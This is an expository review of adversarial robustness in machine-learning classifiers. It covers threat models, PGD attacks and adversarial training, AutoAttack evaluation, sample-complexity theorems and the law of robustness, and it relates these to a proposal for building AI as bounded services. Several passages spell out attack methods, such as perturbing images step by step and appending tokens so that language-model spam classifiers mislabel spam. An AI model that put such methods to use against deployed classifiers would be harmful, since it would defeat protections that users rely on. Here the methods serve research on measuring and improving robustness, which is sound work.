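# Does Adversarial Robustness Require Larger and More General Models?

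## What robustness is and what "larger" and "more general" mean

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers study it mostly in classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam, or cat, dog and truck. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) notes that people working on spam filters and malware detectors encountered the problem first. It became a central topic after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a hardly perceptible change to a picture could make an image network misclassify it, and that the same change could cause errors in a second network trained on different data.

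Making a classifier robust takes a lot of resources. This may be because current methods are immature, or because robustness requires more data, larger models or broader abilities than ordinary accuracy does. The answer matters for the design of AI systems, because many systems built for narrow tasks face people who want them to fail.

### An image and an email

The best-known example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a picture that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda". For every number in the image, they computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then moved it by 0.007 in that direction. That step matches the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but the network labelled the new one "gibbon" (*Adversarial Attacks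 and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

Such a small change can have a large effect because it is spread over many inputs. A linear unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. With n inputs and weights of average size m, shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. A colour picture 224 pixels square holds about 150,000 numbers, so shifts too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur in them.

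Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024), in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, attacked spam classifiers by appending a few tokens (words or fragments of words) to a message. A spam email with ten odd tokens at the end is still spam, but the classifier may now label it legitimate.

Both are adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that a model gets them wrong while the correct answer stays the same.

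### Threat models and scores

The "stated limits" matter because nobody can defend a classifier against an attacker who may replace the panda with a real gibbon. A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change, and by how much. The maximum change is called the perturbation budget, written ε. In the most common threat model for images, the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of the brightness range and knows everything about the model, including its weights (a "white-box" attack). In the spam case, the attacker may add ten tokens but may not change the rest of the email.

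Researchers choose the budget so that the correct answer should not change, and this mostly works. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed attacked images to people and estimated that about a tenth no longer fitted their original label.

Three scores recur throughout the literature:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly.
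- Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack.
- Attack success rate is the share of inputs classified correctly before the attack that the model gets wrong after it.

Attack success rate leaves out inputs that the model got wrong before the attack. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that an error on such an input might show a lack of ability rather than a lack of robustness. The rate can be calculated from clean and robust accuracy. If a model has a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8%, the attack succeeded on 41.5% of all inputs, which is about 48% of the inputs the model originally got right.

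### Training for the average and training for the worst case

Standard training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. The loss L is a number that measures how wrong the model is on an input x with correct label y, and D is the distribution from which the examples come:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,L(\theta,x,y)\,\big]$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the average. Here δ is the alteration and S is the set of alterations that the threat model allows:

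$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\,\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed change that does the most harm, and the defender solves the outer minimum by choosing parameters for which even that change does little harm. If the whole expression is close to zero, no allowed attack works, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

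Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (It climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the better word.) With the settings that Bartoldson and colleagues used, it runs as follows:

1. Add random noise to the image, within the budget of 8/255.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives for each pixel value the direction that makes the model more wrong.
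3. Move every value by 2/255 in that direction.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than 8/255 from the original. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds.

Four steps in the same direction take a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget, so the remaining steps can correct earlier ones. The panda attack works the same way but takes only one step.

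Adversarial training applies PGD inside the training loop. For each batch, the training program attacks every image using the model's current parameters, keeps the correct labels, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images. Each adjustment changes the model, so the next batch needs new attacks. Mądry and colleagues justified the procedure with a theorem from optimisation, which shows that for smooth functions, a small step down the gradient at the worst-case input also lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the team's experiments.

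On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their network scored 99.2% after standard training, but only 6.4% when they attacked it with a single gradient step. After adversarial training, it scored 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack they tried. Adversarial training takes more computation and usually lowers clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that a training step with a ten-round attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust image models with standard models of the same or similar design and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was 3.5 to 17.5 points lower on average, depending on the dataset and threat model.

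### Why weak attacks flatter a defence

Measuring true robust accuracy would require checking every allowed change to every test image, which is computationally infeasible. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. The model may be robust on those images, or the attack may have failed to find a change that fools it, so the measured figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

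A network's measured robustness can vary widely with the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues tested one adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

Some defences make PGD give misleading results, often without their inventors noticing. If a network is extremely confident in the correct class, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no gradient to follow. Multiplying all the network's output scores by a large constant has this effect without changing any of its decisions, so the network looks robust to PGD but is as fragile as before.

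Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to catch such cases. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the model's answer, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. They ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 of the models. One defence fell from a reported 31.4% to zero, although one of the two PGD versions, run alone, had left it at 89.5%. A result from 2018 or 2019 that rests on a single homemade attack therefore deserves little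 trust, whatever it implies about model size or data.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard of the same name that scores image models with AutoAttack under fixed perturbation budgets. The leaderboard excludes defences that tend to obstruct attacks without adding robustness, such as models that answer at random or have no usable gradient, and it invites outsiders to submit attacks tailored to a particular model. Its most robust CIFAR-10 entry in Bunzel's survey has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. Even a perfect score would not show that a model is robust to every attack. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient, and a real spammer can rewrite the whole email.

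### More data, more parameters, more generality

"Robustness needs bigger, more general models" runs together three claims that could be true or false separately.

The data claim concerns sample complexity, the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given error. Schmidt and colleagues compare standard error, the probability that the classifier gets a random input wrong, with robust error, the probability that it gets at least one allowed alteration of the input wrong. The claim is that a low robust error takes more examples than a low standard error.

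The claim about size concerns capacity, or how complicated a function the model can represent, which researchers mostly measure by counting parameters. Mądry and colleagues illustrate why robustness might require more capacity with two groups of points on a page that a straight line separates. If a square around each point marks everywhere an attacker could move it, the line cuts through some of the squares, and a boundary that avoids them all has to bend. In their experiments, small networks that could learn an accurate classifier by standard training gave every image the same label when trained adversarially.

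The generality claim is that a robust model must have internal features that are also useful for tasks it was not trained for. Neither of the other claims implies it. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of up to 316 million parameters on up to 300 million synthetic images, but every image belonged to the same ten classes, so the task remained narrow. Conversely, the smallest spam classifier in the 2025 study by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues has 7.6 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model, but it began as a network trained on about 300 billion tokens of varied text.

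"General" can mean three things, each measured differently. It can mean that the model's training data covered many subjects, sources and kinds of input. It can mean that the model's features transfer, which researchers test by training a simple classifier on top of the existing features and checking how well it does on a new task. Or it can mean that the finished system can do tasks other than its assigned one, which researchers test by giving it such tasks. A system can be general in one sense but not another. To make their spam classifiers, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues took language models trained on broad data and replaced the output layer with one that chooses between two labels. The features may well transfer, but the finished system can only sort email.

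What robustness requires in principle may also differ from what helps with present methods. Schmidt and colleagues prove a lower bound that covers every possible learning algorithm, so their result concerns what is required in principle, though only for a simple artificial data distribution. The collapse of Mądry's small networks is a result about one training method. There may be no small robust network for the task, or one may exist that PGD training fails to find. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same distinction in 2014. A network with enough hidden units can approximate any function as closely as one likes, including a robust one, but training may not find that function. Failures of small models, however many, can therefore only suggest that robustness requires larger and more general models, and a single small, narrow model that withstood strong attacks would refute that claim.

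### What hangs on it: AI as bounded services

These distinctions bear on a proposal for building advanced AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Drexler (2019) argued for picturing very capable AI as a large and growing collection of services rather than a single agent with its own goals. Each service would be developed for a bounded task, and developing new services would itself be a service. He argued that stable products built for specific purposes are well suited to extensive testing before deployment, and that a system that translates documents does not need the machinery for improving itself.

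Drexler's proposal allows services to have broad knowledge of the world. His main example is translation, and a good translator needs to know about chemistry, sport and human motives. As he puts it, "Bounding task focus does not require bounding world knowledge". So his proposal would survive if robustness turned out to need broad training data or transferable features, although transferable features would make a service easier to turn to other uses. More parameters would make services more expensive but no less bounded. The proposal would be damaged if a service could resist attack only by being competent well beyond its task. Drexler leaves open how many tasks resemble translation, where the user normally wants the system to succeed. A spam filter or a malware scanner works for one person but takes its inputs from another, who may want it to fail.

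This leads to the conjecture that if only general models can withstand hostile inputs, services that face attackers will not stay narrow, whatever their designers intend. The same could happen even if robustness does not require generality in principle, because competition might push out narrow models if general ones were much easier to make robust with the methods developers have. Evidence against the conjecture would be a system that can do little outside one task but withstands attackers who know how it works and have time to search for its mistakes.

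## Two Gaussian clusters: a proof that robustness can need more data

The claim about data has a simpler proof than the claims about size and generality. Schmidt and colleagues devised a classification problem simple enough that they could calculate how many examples a learner needs with and without an attacker, and the two numbers can differ greatly.

In their Gaussian model, an input x is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The inputs of one class scatter around a centre θ and those of the other around −θ, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate:

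$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \lVert\theta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{d}$$

A typical coordinate of θ has magnitude about 1, so σ alone determines how much the two clusters overlap. The learner sees n labelled examples but not θ. The attacker may move each coordinate of a new input by up to ε.

A natural way to learn is to multiply each training input by its label, so that they all point roughly towards θ, and then take the average:

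$$\hat{w} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

The resulting classifier is a single linear unit with the coordinates of ŵ as its weights, and it answers with the sign of the total. Schmidt and colleagues proved three things about this problem:

- Theorem 4: if σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), a single example is enough, with high probability, for a clean error of at most 1%.
- Theorem 5: the average of n examples has a robust error of at most 1% once n reaches a constant times ε²√d. (For very small budgets, below ¼d^(−1/4), one example is still enough.)
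- Theorem 6: if σ equals a constant times d^(1/4), any learner with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples has an expected robust error of almost one half. Giving every input the same label does as well.

Robustness therefore requires about ε²√d examples, up to constants and a logarithmic factor, while ordinary accuracy requires one example. Theorem 6 holds for every kind of model, even with unlimited computing power.

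### An example with 10,000 coordinates

In this example, d = 10,000, every coordinate of the centre θ is 1, the noise is σ = 5 and the budget is ε = 0.5. The noise and the budget are larger than the proofs of Theorems 4 and 5 allow, but the errors are easy to calculate directly.

The margin is the classifier's total multiplied by the correct label, so a positive margin means a correct answer. As in the panda attack, the attacker does best by shifting every coordinate by ε, here in whichever direction lowers the margin. This reduces the margin by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

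After one training example, each weight is 1 plus noise of size 5. The positive and negative errors in the weights mostly cancel in the margin, so the average margin is 10,000. Noise in a new input makes the margin vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 2,550. An unaltered input is misclassified only if its margin falls nearly four standard deviations below the average, which happens about 0.005% of the time.

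In the sum of absolute weights, nothing cancels. The average absolute weight is about 4.07, so the sum is about 40,700 and the attacker can subtract about 20,300, twice the average margin. Noise that barely affects clean accuracy gives the attacker most of this power. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n and leaves the average margin where it was:

| Training examples | Average clean margin | Standard deviation of the margin | What the attacker can subtract | Robust error |
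|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,550 | 20,300 | over 99.99% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,350 | 10,800 | 71% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 940 | 7,500 | 0.4% |
| Unlimited | 10,000 | 500 | 5,000 | practically 0 |

With nine examples, the robust error is 1.2%, so ten is the smallest number that brings it below 1%. The last row shows that a robust classifier exists, but one example doesn't provide enough information to find it.

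### Why no algorithm does better

To rule out a better method than averaging that needs less data, Schmidt and colleagues drew θ at random, taking each coordinate from a standard Gaussian. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is m, the average ŵ multiplied by n/(σ² + n). Given only these examples, the learner should expect new inputs with label +1 to scatter around m and those with label −1 to scatter around −m, with the same spread.

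Now suppose that no coordinate of m is larger than ε. The attacker can then subtract m from every positive input and add it to every negative one. After this shift, both classes have the same distribution, centered at zero, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average. The attack requires the training data but not the classifier, so the same shift works against any classifier trained on those data.

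The coordinates of m typically have size √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of the d coordinates is about √(2 log d) times that. The attack therefore stays within the budget as long as n is below roughly ε²σ²/log d.

This expression contains σ² rather than √d. The √d appears because Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow as d^(1/4), about as fast as it can while one example is still enough for clean accuracy. Multiplying d by 16 then doubles the noise and quadruples the number of examples needed for robustness, apart from the logarithm. In the example, d rises to 160,000 and σ to 10. The number of training examples at which the attacker wins half the time rises from about 5 to about 19. The number needed to bring robust error below 1% rises less, from 10 to 27, because the noise in the new input averages out over more coordinates. If σ stayed at 5, extra coordinates would not raise the requirement.

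The lower bound is better at showing how the number of examples needed grows with dimension than at predicting the number itself. Its constants are so loose that at 10,000 coordinates it does not rule out one example being enough. It also assumes that the learner does not know θ in advance. Someone who already knew that every coordinate of θ was 1 would need no data, and Schmidt and colleagues suggest that building more prior knowledge into image models could likewise reduce the number of examples they need.

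The fragile classifier trained on one example and the robust one trained on ten are both linear, with 10,000 weights each. With only one example, a larger model would not have helped. The extra examples don't have to be varied either, since they all come from the same two clusters. The theorem therefore supports the claim about data, but not the claims about parameters and generality.

### A problem where rounding removes the gap

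A small change in the data can remove the need for extra data. In the second model that Schmidt and colleagues studied, every coordinate is +1 or −1. The two classes have fixed, opposite patterns of signs, and each coordinate of an input matches its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ. With 10,000 coordinates that each match 62.5% of the time (τ = 0.125), one training example again gives a clean error of at most 1%.

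Linear classifiers again need many more examples once there is an attacker. For budgets ε below 3τ, they need at least a constant times ε²d/log d examples. Since τ is of the order of d^(−1/4), this comes to about √d, as in the Gaussian model. Above 3τ, which is 0.375 here, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, no matter how much data it is trained on.

Adding a single non-linear step before classification changes this. The step replaces every number that is zero or more with +1 and every negative number with −1. An attacker with a budget below 1 cannot push +1 below zero or −1 up to zero, so the rounding restores the original input exactly. The step has no parameters to learn, and with it one training example gives a robust error of at most 1% against any such attack. The amount of data needed for robustness can therefore depend on details of the inputs that don't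 affect clean accuracy, and a designer who knows those details may be able to avoid needing the extra data.

The handwritten digits of MNIST come close to this model, because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer, which reduced what the network could represent. The network then needed significantly fewer images to become robust. Even with standard training, the layer gave nearly the best robustness then known against attacks with a budget of 0.1. Thresholding can flatten the gradients that PGD follows, so the measured robustness may be somewhat too high. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs contain many intermediate shades, the layer made no significant difference.

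### Measuring the gap on real images

The same team tested whether real images behave like the Gaussian clusters. They trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers from street photographs. For each subset and attack strength, they kept the best result across several training budgets and network sizes, to measure the effect of the data rather than the quality of one model. On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took significantly more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, the only dataset large enough to show both accuracies levelling off, clean accuracy did so well before robust accuracy.

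CIFAR-10 gives the clearest sign that robustness was limited by a lack of data. An adversarially trained network classified nearly all training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images. This difference of about 50 points is called the robust generalisation gap. The network classified about 87% of clean test images correctly, so most of its failures appeared only under attack. It had enough capacity to fit the training images under attack, but what it learned did not carry over well to new images.

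### Do the extra examples need labels?

Labelling is often the expensive part of collecting data, and much of the extra requirement turns out not to involve labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, reasoned that robustness mostly asks a classifier to give the same answer throughout the neighbourhood of each input, and checking this takes no label. Meanwhile, a small labelled set is often enough to train a classifier that is accurate but fragile, and that classifier can label the rest. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

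1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples in the standard way.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled examples.
3. Train a new classifier on both sets with a loss that penalises changes of answer under attack.

In the 10,000-coordinate example, the classifier trained on one labelled input mislabels about one new input in 20,000. It can therefore label the other nine inputs, and the result will almost certainly be the same as with ten true labels. Carmon and colleagues proved that the method works even when the first classifier is much worse. Wrong labels shorten the averaged vector, but it still points towards θ as long as clearly more than half the labels are right, and averaging more inputs reduces the noise around it. The proof guarantees success with 72 times as many inputs as their corresponding result for labelled data, and this factor does not grow with d. In *Are Labels Required for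 Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) independently proved a similar result, showing that one labelled example and a constant times ε²√d unlabelled ones suffice.

In image experiments, both teams likewise found that adding unlabelled images raised robust accuracy almost as much as adding labelled ones. Carmon and colleagues trained on 73,000 labelled SVHN images and measured a robust accuracy of 75.3% at a budget of 4/255. Adding 531,000 images without their labels raised it to 86.0%, and adding them with their true labels raised it to 86.4%. On CIFAR-10, Uesato and colleagues reached 32.5% with 4,000 labelled images, 54.1% after adding 32,000 unlabelled ones and 55.5% when those had labels too. When they deliberately mislabelled half of the extra images, robust accuracy fell by less than 10 points.

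CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so going beyond it meant finding new ones. Carmon and colleagues used a classifier to pick 500,000 likely matches from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger web collection from which CIFAR-10 came. Against their strongest PGD attack at 8/255, robust accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the best earlier method that used only the labelled set. Clean accuracy rose as well, from 84.9% to 89.7%. The first 100,000 images brought about half the gain. Distorting and cropping the existing images more aggressively brought essentially none, so the networks needed new pictures. (Later teams generated them artificially.)

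The new pictures also had to be relevant. Uesato and colleagues drew on the same web collection with a similar filter. With 200,000 extra images, their network reached 53.4% accuracy under a stronger attack. With 500,000, accuracy fell to 49.0%, which they attributed to the larger number of pictures outside the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues still saw a benefit when half of the added images were random, but in their theory, if only a fraction α of the unlabelled inputs belong to the task, the number of relevant inputs required rises by a factor of 1/α. This evidence suggests that the way to make a narrow service robust is to collect more of the inputs it already handles. An email provider, for example, has plenty of unlabelled email.

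### When more data makes the clean loss worse

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, showed that more data can widen the gap in clean performance between robust and standard models. They used Gaussian clusters with a simplified loss, equal to minus the margin, and limited the size of each weight. Standard training then gives every weight the largest allowed size, with the sign of that coordinate's average in the training data. Robust training does this only where the average is larger than ε in magnitude. It sets the other weights to zero, because the attacker could make those coordinates favor the wrong class.

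Suppose the true mean of a coordinate is above ε. With very few examples, its measured average could be almost anything. As examples accumulate, the average becomes more likely to fall between zero and ε, where standard training uses the coordinate correctly but robust training discards it, so the difference in clean loss grows. With still more data, the average settles near the true mean and the difference shrinks. In the earlier example, with a mean of 1, noise of 5 and ε of 0.5, the theorem shows that the difference grows for at least the first 37 examples.

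If the true mean is below ε, the average settles in the range where robust training discards the coordinate, and the gap never closes. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) considers the robust model's clean loss alone and proves that, for such strong attackers, every further example raises this loss once the training set is large enough.

These results are weaker than they sound. An attacker whose budget exceeds the mean of every coordinate can move the centre of each cluster past the midpoint between them, so no classifier could be robust and training for robustness cannot succeed. The simplified loss also rewards large margins, whether or not they prevent errors. With the earlier example's numbers and ten training examples, the standard and robust models both have average clean margins of about ten standard deviations. Neither makes mistakes on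 clean inputs, although the difference in loss is still growing. Both papers' theorems concern performance on clean inputs, so they give no reason to think that extra data would make a model less robust.

### A problem that needs exponentially many examples

In the Gaussian model, the number of examples needed for robustness grows with the square root of the dimension, so large datasets can contain enough. Prach and Lampert (2024) constructed a problem in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* where this number grows exponentially. The first d−1 coordinates of each input are random signs, +1 or −1. An arbitrary table assigns a label to each of the 2^(d−1) possible combinations of signs. The last coordinate encodes the label as a tiny number, +δ or −δ.

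Reading the last coordinate gives perfect clean accuracy without any training data. An attacker with a budget of δ can set that coordinate to zero, and then the label can be recovered only from the table. A perfectly robust classifier exists, because one could round the other coordinates and look up the label. But each training example reveals at most one entry of the table, and the remaining entries could be anything. Averaged over all possible tables, the robust error after n examples is at least ½ − n/2^d. With 30 coordinates, it is still at least 49.9% after a million examples.

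The result describes a worst case, not a typical one, because it uses an arbitrary table of labels. Real labels have regularities that learning depends on, such as the resemblance between pictures of cats. The robust rule in this problem is also very large, and related constructions give lower bounds on network size.

Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the same structure in CIFAR-10. They split the images into 3,072 directions and removed the 512 along which the images vary most. The remaining directions held about 2% of the variation, but a standard network trained on them still reached about 85% clean accuracy. Photographs evidently contain many faint signals that predict the label and that a small alteration can erase.

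They also measured the effect of more training data, using networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, which means that a network's output never changes by more than its input does. This makes it possible to prove that no allowed change to an image alters the answer, so the scores do not depend on how good an attack is. On subsets of CIFAR-10, with total computation held constant, each doubling of the training data added about 5 points of provable robust accuracy. More computation on the same data helped much less.

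The networks could also fit the whole CIFAR-10 training set robustly, so Prach and Lampert concluded that capacity was not the current bottleneck. They expect larger models to help once datasets grow by a few orders of magnitude. Uesato and colleagues reached a capacity limit with less data. After they added 200,000 images, their 34-layer network could no longer fit even the training data well under attack, and a 106-layer version raised robust accuracy from 53.4% to 56.3%.

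## The law of robustness: a proof that smooth fitting needs many parameters

The 34-layer network in Uesato's experiment reached its limit on one dataset with one training method, and another method might have made it more robust. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves a result about model size that holds for nearly every kind of model, regardless of how it is trained. Solving n equations generally takes n unknowns, and each training example is like an equation the model has to satisfy, so about n parameters are usually enough to fit n examples. Bubeck and Sellke showed that if the inputs have d dimensions and the fitted function also has to be smooth, the model needs about nd parameters.

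Smoothness here means a small Lipschitz constant L, which is the most the output can change per unit change in the input. If the sign of a model's output is its answer and the output for some input is 1, an attacker must change that input by at least 1/L to flip the answer. For inputs of length about 1, L = 2 guarantees that the model resists any change up to half that length, while L = 100 guarantees it only up to a hundredth.

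The theorem also requires noise in the labels. Suppose the correct label is +1 or −1, but a random tenth of the labels in the dataset are wrong. Someone who knows the correct label for each example, but not which labels in the dataset are wrong, minimises the average squared error by predicting 0.8 or −0.8. That minimum is 0.36, which is the noise level, σ². A model with clearly lower training error must have memorised some of the mistakes.

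Let γ be the amount by which the training error falls below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, with high probability, every function f that the model can express satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 \le \sigma^2-\gamma \quad\Longrightarrow\quad L \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where p is the number of parameters and the sign ≳ leaves out constants and logarithms. With p close to n, L has to be at least about √d, and keeping L constant as the data grow takes about nd parameters. In between, halving L takes four times as many parameters.

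### Smooth functions are nearly constant in high dimensions

The factor d comes from a property of the data called isoperimetry. For example, on a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, the first coordinate is a function that ranges from −1 to 1 and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The squares of a point's 10,000 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 0.01. If the data points are spread evenly over the sphere, the function lies between −0.05 and 0.05 at more than 99.9999% of them, and random sampling practically never finds a point where it is close to 1.

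A distribution satisfies isoperimetry if every smooth function behaves like this. For every function f with Lipschitz constant L and every distance t from its average,

$$\Pr\big(\,|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\,\big)\;\le\; 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big)$$

The constant c depends on the distribution, and is 1 for a Gaussian cloud whose points have a typical length of 1. The function's values stay closer to their average in higher dimensions, while a steeper function can spread them out. Spheres, cubes and some curved surfaces with fewer dimensions than the space around them also satisfy isoperimetry. The theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions, so the data may form several clusters, perhaps one for each class.

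### From one function to every function

The proof starts with a single function, fixed before seeing the data. Suppose the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1. If the function's average value is zero or less, an output of +1 is at least 1 above the average. If the average is positive, an output of −1 is more than 1 below it. In either case, about half of the examples have the label that is far from the average, and isoperimetry limits the probability that the function outputs that label on any one of them to 2exp(−d/(2cL²)). The examples are independent, so these probabilities multiply, and the function matches all n labels with probability at most exp(−nd/L²), up to constants.

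But a model can express many functions, and training picks one after seeing the data. The proof handles this with a union bound. The probability that at least one of N functions fits is at most N times the probability for a single function. If log N is much smaller than nd/L², almost certainly none of them fits. Since log N is roughly proportional to the number of parameters p, p has to be at least about nd/L², which is the law of robustness rearranged.

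For example, take 100 inputs from a Gaussian cloud in 10,000 dimensions, 50 with each label. The probability that a single function with L = 1 matches all the labels is below 10^(−108,000). A model that stores each parameter in 32 bits can express at most 2^(32p) functions. If it has fewer than about 11,000 parameters, there is practically no chance that any of its functions with L = 1 fits all the labels. If L can be as high as 10, this threshold drops to about 110 parameters, close to the number of examples.

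Trained models rarely match every label exactly, so the full proof uses the noise, which is the difference between each label and its expected value. If a model's training error is below the noise level, its outputs must correlate with the noise. This is again very unlikely for one fixed smooth function, and the union bound shows that it remains unlikely for every smooth function in a class with too few parameters.

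The union bound covers every function the model can express, so the law holds however the parameters are found. Training a large network and then distilling it, which means training a small network to imitate it, therefore doesn't get around the law, because the small network can still express only the functions its own parameters allow. Bubeck and Sellke also considered small networks made by keeping s of the p weights in a large one. Choosing which weights to keep adds some freedom, but there are at most p^s choices, so the large network's size enters the bound only through its logarithm, which is about 21 for a billion weights. Distillation would avoid the law only if the large network were exponentially large.

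Extremely large parameters are another possible loophole, because a single number with enough digits could encode a whole table of labels. The theorem excludes this by limiting parameter size. Bubeck and Sellke showed that some limit is necessary by constructing a three-layer network that violates the law with one enormous adjustable parameter.

For two-layer networks, the law may hold without any limit on the weights. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured that any such network with k neurons that fits n random labels has L of at least about √(n/k), whatever its weights. Each neuron has about d weights, so this is the same law stated in neurons instead of parameters. Under the conjecture, fitting smoothly takes one neuron per example, which is d times as many as fitting alone takes.

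They tested the conjecture by training two-layer networks to fit 10,000 random labels, with the input dimension d ranging from 10 to 5,000, and recording the steepest slope among 1,000 random points. With one neuron per example, the slope stayed roughly constant as d rose. With ten neurons for every d examples, it grew in proportion to √d.

*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proved the conjecture, up to a logarithmic factor, for networks of ReLU neurons, the most common type. A ReLU neuron outputs zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line, which puts a kink in the network's function. Kinks in different places cannot cancel each other, so a smooth function can contain only mild ones, however large the network's weights are. This limits the variety of smooth functions enough for the counting argument to work. For other types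 of neuron, the conjecture is still partly open.

### A smooth model that only stores its training data

Bubeck and Sellke also showed that about nd parameters are enough. Their construction stores all n training inputs and their labels, which takes n(d+1) numbers. It places a smooth bump around each stored input that equals the label at the centre and falls to zero at a distance of 1. In high dimensions, random inputs are almost always further apart than that, so no bump changes the function's value at another stored input. The resulting function fits the data perfectly, and its Lipschitz constant does not grow with n or d.

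This model is large and smooth, but it contains no information beyond its training data. On a high-dimensional sphere, a new random input lies at a distance of about 1.4 from every stored one, so the model outputs zero, which is not an answer. A model's parameter count therefore doesn't show how general it is. The number of parameters the law requires depends on the number of training examples and the number of dimensions they vary in, not on how many subjects they cover. Since the proof uses unpredictable noise, knowledge of other subjects would neither reduce that number nor help the model reach it.

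### Handwritten digits and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with an experiment by Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, and called the comparison highly speculative. MNIST has n = 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. The pixels of a handwritten digit don't vary independently, so the relevant d is probably an effective dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the images differ. Two studies that Bubeck and Sellke cite put it slightly above 10. They used a range of 15 to 150, which makes nd somewhere between 900,000 and 9 million. Leaving out all constants, the formula gives these minimum values for L:

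| Parameters | √(nd/p) with d = 15 | √(nd/p) with d = 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 (one per image) | 3.9 | 12.2 |
| 200,000 | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| 900,000 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 3 million | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 9 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Mądry and colleagues began with a very small network of roughly 13,000 parameters, with two convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a hidden layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled all these widths and trained each network adversarially, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3 of the brightness range. By Bubeck and Sellke's reading, robust accuracy jumped from about 10%, which a network gets by always naming the same digit, to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters. It reached about 95% at 3 million.

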